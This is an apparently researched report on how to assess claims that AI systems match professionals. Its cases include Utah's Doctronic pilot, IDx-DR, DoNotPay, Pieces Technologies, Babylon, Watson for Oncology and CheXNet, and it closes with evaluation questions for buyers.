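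Meanwhile, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the program had grown to four pilots by October. Stevens (2026) says in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new ones extend to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello had warned of this kind of scope creep, although she considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk.

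Doctronic's contract lists agreement rates as benchmarks but never says how high they have to be. Under a newer contract, the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would have met the first threshold. A system with four disagreements in 250 requests would meet that threshold, even though its true disagreement rate could be as high as 4%. Agreement rates also don't count problems that the AI and the physician both miss.

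### An eye-screening system that researchers tested for work alone

Researchers showed with IDx-DR how to test a system for work without supervision. The system examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image.

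*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a short training course, as they would in real use. The software then either referred the patient to an eye specialist or recommended another screening in 12 months.

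| | IDx-DR trial | Doctronic's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect more than mild retinopathy | Decide on renewals of up to 192 drugs |
| Pass mark | Sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 82.5%, set in advance | None in the contract |
| Who decided what was correct | An independent reading center | Doctronic's physicians |
| What they could see | Wider photographs and a 3D scan that the AI didn't have | The information the AI had collected |
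| Result | Sensitivity 87.2%, specificity 90.7% | 91% agreement with renewals |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system correctly clears. These are more useful than a single agreement rate, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences. The reading center's extra images matter even more, because they let the graders find disease that the AI's photographs might not show. Doctronic's reviewers had no comparable extra information.

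The trial had weaknesses. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial, and its founder led it. The trial didn't follow patients to see whether screening saved anyone's sight, or compare the system with eye doctors on the same photographs. The system also missed about one case in eight. That may be acceptable when the disease usually develops slowly and patients are due back in a year, but missing one in eight dangerous drug interactions would be alarming.

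All this was possible because the task was narrow. A reading center can settle whether an eye has retinopathy, but there is no equivalent authority on whether to renew a prescription for any of 192 drugs. A company could still use the method by starting with one group of drugs, such as those for high cholesterol, and agreeing in advance which facts in a patient's full record would make a renewal wrong.

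### What to ask for before each step

Utah may soon distinguish these levels of supervision in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from November with three classes of medical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved protocol, and a professional reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a professional's evaluation of the specific output for the specific person before that person receives it. By that definition, only the first of Doctronic's three phases includes meaningful review.

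Each time a company reduces supervision, it removes something that used to catch errors. It should first show that those errors are rare or that something else will catch them.

Before relying on reviewers, the company should measure how good they are. It can mix invented requests that contain a known danger, such as two drugs that shouldn't be taken together, into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they stop. If they stop only half, their approval is weak evidence that the other cases were safe. The company can also mix in sound requests to measure how often reviewers overrule the AI for no good reason. These two rates give c and f in the formula above.

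Before the company moves review to after decisions take effect, it needs the error rate of the AI's original, uncorrected decisions, because a bad decision could then reach the patient. A supervised pilot can provide this rate if the software saves each original decision. Physicians from outside the company should judge a random sample without seeing the AI's answer, using the full medical record and a call to the patient. Severe errors need their own pass mark, and by the rule of three, showing that they are rare enough will probably take thousands of cases without one. Decisions about high-risk drugs should be counted separately or still be reviewed before they take effect.

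It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision in time. A physician who spots a bad prescription renewal the same afternoon can phone the patient before they take the first pill, but a week later may be too late. A law firm can usually correct a routine letter the next day, but it may not be able to fix a missed filing deadline.

**Before reviewers check only a sample** of the AI's renewals, at least some of the evidence must come from what happens to patients. Sampling measures how often things go wrong, but it protects only the patients in the sample. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and makes ten serious errors, a 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign people who need a renewal to the AI or to the usual process, then count hospital visits, overdue blood tests and days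 without medicine. This would also test the state's claim that easier renewals help people stay on their treatment.

A good record with cholesterol drugs is not evidence about insulin, so new drugs should go back to full review. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, a class that includes popular weight-loss injections. A version of the model that the company has tuned to approve more should also go back to full review.

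Emanuel claims that the doctor makes things worse, and a clinic could test this without leaving any patient unprotected. For each patient, the software would save the AI's plan before the doctor saw it, and the doctor would then treat the patient as usual. Independent physicians who had examined the patient would rate the AI's plan and the doctor's without knowing which was which, and count serious errors separately. If the AI's original plans were safer across thousands of patients, the doctor's veto would be hard to defend on safety grounds. A trial that let the AI act alone would then be a reasonable next step.

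## Look for independent retests and regulators' findings

When a company announces a professional-level system, usually only the company has tested it, and occasionally nobody has. Regulators and outside researchers have re-examined several well-known claims, as Martínez did with GPT-4's bar exam percentile. Most of those systems are now out of date, but a buyer can look for the same weaknesses in the evidence for a new one.

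### A robot lawyer that nobody had tested

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company promised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website also displayed a quote, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the robot's work was "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do, but the quote came from a high school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young people.

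The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It said employees hadn't checked the accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and the company hadn't employed or retained lawyers to do it. A short test by a lawyer would have exposed the problem with the chatbot's feature for suing over an assault, which asked users for only a "short phrase" about the incident, then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

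DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). The order also barred the company from claiming, without enough evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

A spokesperson said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago" and services that DoNotPay had long discontinued, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. That doesn't answer the charge about advertising, which reached many more people. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay had promised California's State Bar in January 2022 to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but investigators still found it in the company's app store listing in November 2023. Nobody measured how much worse than a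 lawyer the service was.

### An error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company. An investigation had concluded that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

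Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement therefore didn't establish the true rate, but a hospital could have seen that the claim needed an enormous amount of evidence. By the rule of three, showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. If a clinician needs five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had generated over 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for such a test, so a hospital could have asked how many of them someone had checked.

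A hospital also needs to know what the rate counts. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 in 5.4 million summaries, but one per 100,000 sentences would mean about 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences. The definition of "severe" could change the figure just as much. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Any buyer can ask a vendor for the same disclosure or audit.

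### Babylon tests its own chatbot

Unlike DoNotPay, Babylon tested its product. On June 27, 2018, at an event at the Royal College of Physicians in London, the company claimed that its chatbot could diagnose common diseases as well as doctors, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. Part of its evidence was the chatbot's score of 81% on practice questions for the final exam that trainee family doctors (GPs) take in the UK. The exam's average pass mark over five years was 72%, according to Postelnicu's *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*.

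The company's own paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), reports that the chatbot got 13 of 15 questions right on one part of the exam and 27 of 36 on another. The 81% score seems to be the average of those two percentages. Across both parts, the chatbot got 40 of 51 questions right, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 90%, so its true score could have been below the pass mark.

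An answer also counted as right if the correct condition was among the chatbot's first three suggestions. The questions covered only diagnosis, while the pass mark was for the entire exam. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show the chatbot could pass the full exam.

They also compared the chatbot with seven GPs on 100 written cases. Other GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. In the table, recall is the share of cases where the list of possible conditions included the right one, and precision is the share of listed conditions that were right. The last row is calculated from the paper's figures.

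| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Babylon's chatbot | 80.0% | 44.4% |
| All seven doctors | 83.9% | 43.6% |
| The same doctors without Doctor B | 87.3% | 44.7% |

Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, points out in *Paper Review* (2018) that Doctor B did much worse than the other doctors and saw more cases, and that without Doctor B the humans beat the chatbot on every measure. Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied that Doctor B was a registered doctor who regularly saw real patients, and that the chatbot still performed about as well as Doctors A and D.

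Johri has a point, since researchers shouldn't drop a participant for doing badly, and a lead of 0.3 points in precision means nothing. But a comparison whose result can change because of one doctor out of seven is too small to support a claim of equality. Statistical tests would have made this obvious, but the paper included none.

The paper's blinded ratings are also less favorable than its summary suggests. An independent physician and two Babylon GPs rated the lists of conditions without knowing who had produced them.

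| Rater | Chatbot's lists rated "okay" or better | Doctors' lists, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent physician | 83% | 90% |
| First Babylon GP | 52% | 84% |
| Second Babylon GP | 53% | 71% |

Razzaki and colleagues call the independent physician's ratings of the chatbot comparable to those of the doctors because individual doctors ranged from 78% to 98%. By that standard, a system only has to outscore the worst doctor. All three raters rated the chatbot below the doctors' average.

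Babylon's symptom checker did better at advising how urgently to seek care. The independent physician judged 97% of its advice safe, compared with 93% of the doctors' advice. In a later comparison of symptom checkers, Babylon's was one of three that came close to human GPs on safety, according to Medical Device Network. A claim limited to cautious triage of written cases would have been much easier to defend.

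In a critique published in *The Lancet* in November 2018, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong found no convincing evidence that Babylon's chatbot could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and thought it might do significantly worse. One reason for their doubt was that doctors had entered the symptoms, whereas real users would have to describe their own. Johri replied that Babylon's study was a pilot and that the company hadn't meant to claim superiority in natural settings, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018).

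The paper was more careful than the publicity and called for larger studies with real patients. When Undark reported on the symptom checker in 2019, people had used it more than 1.7 million times, but the company still hadn't run a clinical trial. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper, told Undark it was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would never bring the AI into a medical practice on that evidence alone.

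### Watson agrees with its teachers

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and hospitals on five continents had signed up for it by 2017. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation that year by the news site STAT, republished in Scientific American, reported that a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, had trained the system to recommend the treatments they preferred. The training didn't use information about which patients had lived longer.

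Nearly all the public research on Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. One early study, *Assessing The Performance Of Watson For Oncology, A Decision Support System* (2015), tested it on cases from the hospital that had trained it. Good agreement there shows that the software learned the preferences of that hospital's doctors. Elsewhere the results varied enormously. The first four figures below come from Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*, and the last comes from STAT.

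| Country and cancer | Cases | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|---|
| India, lung | 112 | 96.4% |
| India, rectal | 124 | 92.7% |
| India, colon | 126 | 81% |
| South Korea, stomach | 185 | 49% |
| Denmark, unpublished study | not given | about 33% |

Andrew Norden, then an IBM health executive, attributed the Korean result to different treatment guidelines for stomach cancer. That is plausible, so an agreement rate, whether 49% or 96%, doesn't prove that the advice was good or bad.

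Suppose there are two possible treatments for a cancer, and a hospital's doctors choose the better one for 80% of patients. These invented systems show how little concordance reveals:

| System | Chooses the better treatment | Agrees with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the doctors, mistakes included | 80% | 100% |
| Is as accurate as the doctors, but makes unrelated mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Is always right | 100% | 80% |

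A hospital that chose a system by its concordance would favor one that always agreed with its doctors and so could never correct them. To find a system that is always right, researchers would have to track what happens to patients, or at least ask independent specialists to judge the cases where the system and the doctors disagree.

STAT found no independent study of whether Watson worked. All but one of the existing studies came from paying customers, had IBM staff among their authors, or both. Norden, who had left IBM by the time the article appeared, dismissed the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial first, asking whether anyone had run a randomized trial of parachutes. Parachutes don't need one because nearly everyone who jumps without a parachute dies. Watson often recommended what the doctors had already chosen, so any benefit was likely to be small and hard to detect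 without a trial.

A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides by an IBM health executive. IBM's specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the slides, the executive largely blamed the training, which had used a small number of invented patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the bad advice came up in system testing and hadn't gone to actual patients, according to the Advisory Board (2018). If so, testing caught these errors before they reached patients, but hospitals were choosing the product from published agreement rates without seeing the errors.

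Researchers now judge language models in the same way. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, July 2026) reviews 59 studies of AI systems that recommend cancer treatments. In the 26 studies of Watson, agreement with doctors ranged from 23% to 96%. The 15 studies of language models had a median of only 20 patients. Even if a model agreed with the doctors about all 20, it could still disagree about as many as 14% of patients in general. A vendor who advertises that a new model matches a hospital's cancer specialists may be relying on a study of this kind.

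### X-ray software that failed to travel

A system can also do well in a careful test but worse at another hospital. External validation is a test of a system on data and sites that its developer did not use, preferably by independent researchers. Without it, a buyer can't tell how much of a good result depends on where the developer got the data.

CheXNet is the best-known example of an X-ray claim made without this kind of test. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford announced it in 2017, in a paper with "Radiologist-Level Pneumonia Detection" in its title. The program scored 0.435 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. But the 420 test images came from the same US collection as the training images. The radiologists also worked without the patients' histories or earlier scans, which they would normally have.

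In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained similar programs and tested them across hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the programs did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

One experiment shows how that can happen. The researchers trained a program on X-rays from two hospitals, one where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia and one where about 1% did. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

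| Method and test images | Score |
|---|---|
| Program, on new X-rays from the two training hospitals | 0.931 |
| Ranking those X-rays only by which hospital they came from | 0.861 |
| Program, on X-rays from a third hospital network | 0.815 |

Knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from was enough to score 0.861. Zech and colleagues found that such programs can identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly, so part of the program's high score could have come from recognizing the hospital. That doesn't help at a third hospital. They built their own programs rather than testing CheXNet, but they showed that a good score on images from the training hospitals isn't enough evidence of professional-level performance.

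These results are from 2018 and aren't a limit on what radiology AI can do in 2026. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more breast cancers with much less reading. In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The leading evidence now comes from trials with new patients instead of collections of old images.

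A hospital should still check a product on its own scans, because its machines and patients may differ from those in the trial. It could run the software on several hundred recent scans whose results it already knows, without showing the output to anyone treating patients. It should then look at the software's performance on each scanner separately, since a good average can hide poor performance on one machine.

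### Laws about evidence and laws about titles

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's longstanding policy on substantiation, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, even if a later study supports the claim. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, such as a clinical trial, must have it.

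The FTC's *Decision and Order* against DoNotPay requires the company to have "competent and reliable evidence" before it claims that a product performs a professional service like a professional. The FTC defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the work objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. The definition of professional services includes medicine and accounting as well as law, but the order binds only DoNotPay and those working with it.

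The order sets no sample size or pass mark, so people can still disagree about how much evidence is enough. An exam score, for example, could support an advertisement about the exam but hardly one that says a product works like a lawyer. The FTC also doesn't approve claims in advance, so a company that has never faced a case may have excellent evidence, or the FTC may not have looked.

Laws on professional titles govern implied credentials rather than performance. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using terms, in their advertising or functions, that imply a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee" could break this law even if a large trial had shown that it was better than doctors, while a company with no evidence could comply by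 removing the title. Whether "doctor-level" implies a human doctor is debatable, but the law wouldn't require a study either way.

Licensing laws govern who may do the work and can apply even when the work is good, so an alleged violation isn't evidence that a system performs badly. California's State Bar accused DoNotPay of practicing law without a license. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the FTC's complaint but declined to endorse that accusation. He doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice. Permission to operate isn't evidence of performance either, so Utah's waiver for Doctronic didn't show that its AI renews prescriptions safely.

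### Questions to put to a new claim

1. **What had the company tested when it first made the claim?** Ask for the date and the full results. DoNotPay would have had nothing to send.
2. **Who wrote the cases, decided the right answers and marked the work?** If the developer or its customers did all three, treat the result as a reason to run an independent test.
3. **Does the result depend on a few people or on how the company counted?** Recalculate it without the weakest human, and with only the first answer counted as correct.
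4. **What is each percentage a percentage of?** An error rate needs a unit, a definition of an error and the number of outputs that somebody checked.
5. **Did the system agree with professionals, or was it right?** Ask who judged the disagreements and whether they knew which answer was the AI's.
6. **Has anyone tested it at a site that supplied no training data?** If so, ask for the results from each site, including the worst one.
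7. **Which results count against the claim?** The FTC's order requires DoNotPay to keep any test that contradicts or qualifies its advertising for five years. A buyer can ask any vendor for such tests and put the request in the contract.
8. **How did the company answer its critics?** New data from independent researchers is a good answer. If the company says that the tested version is out of date, ask for the same test on the version it sells now.
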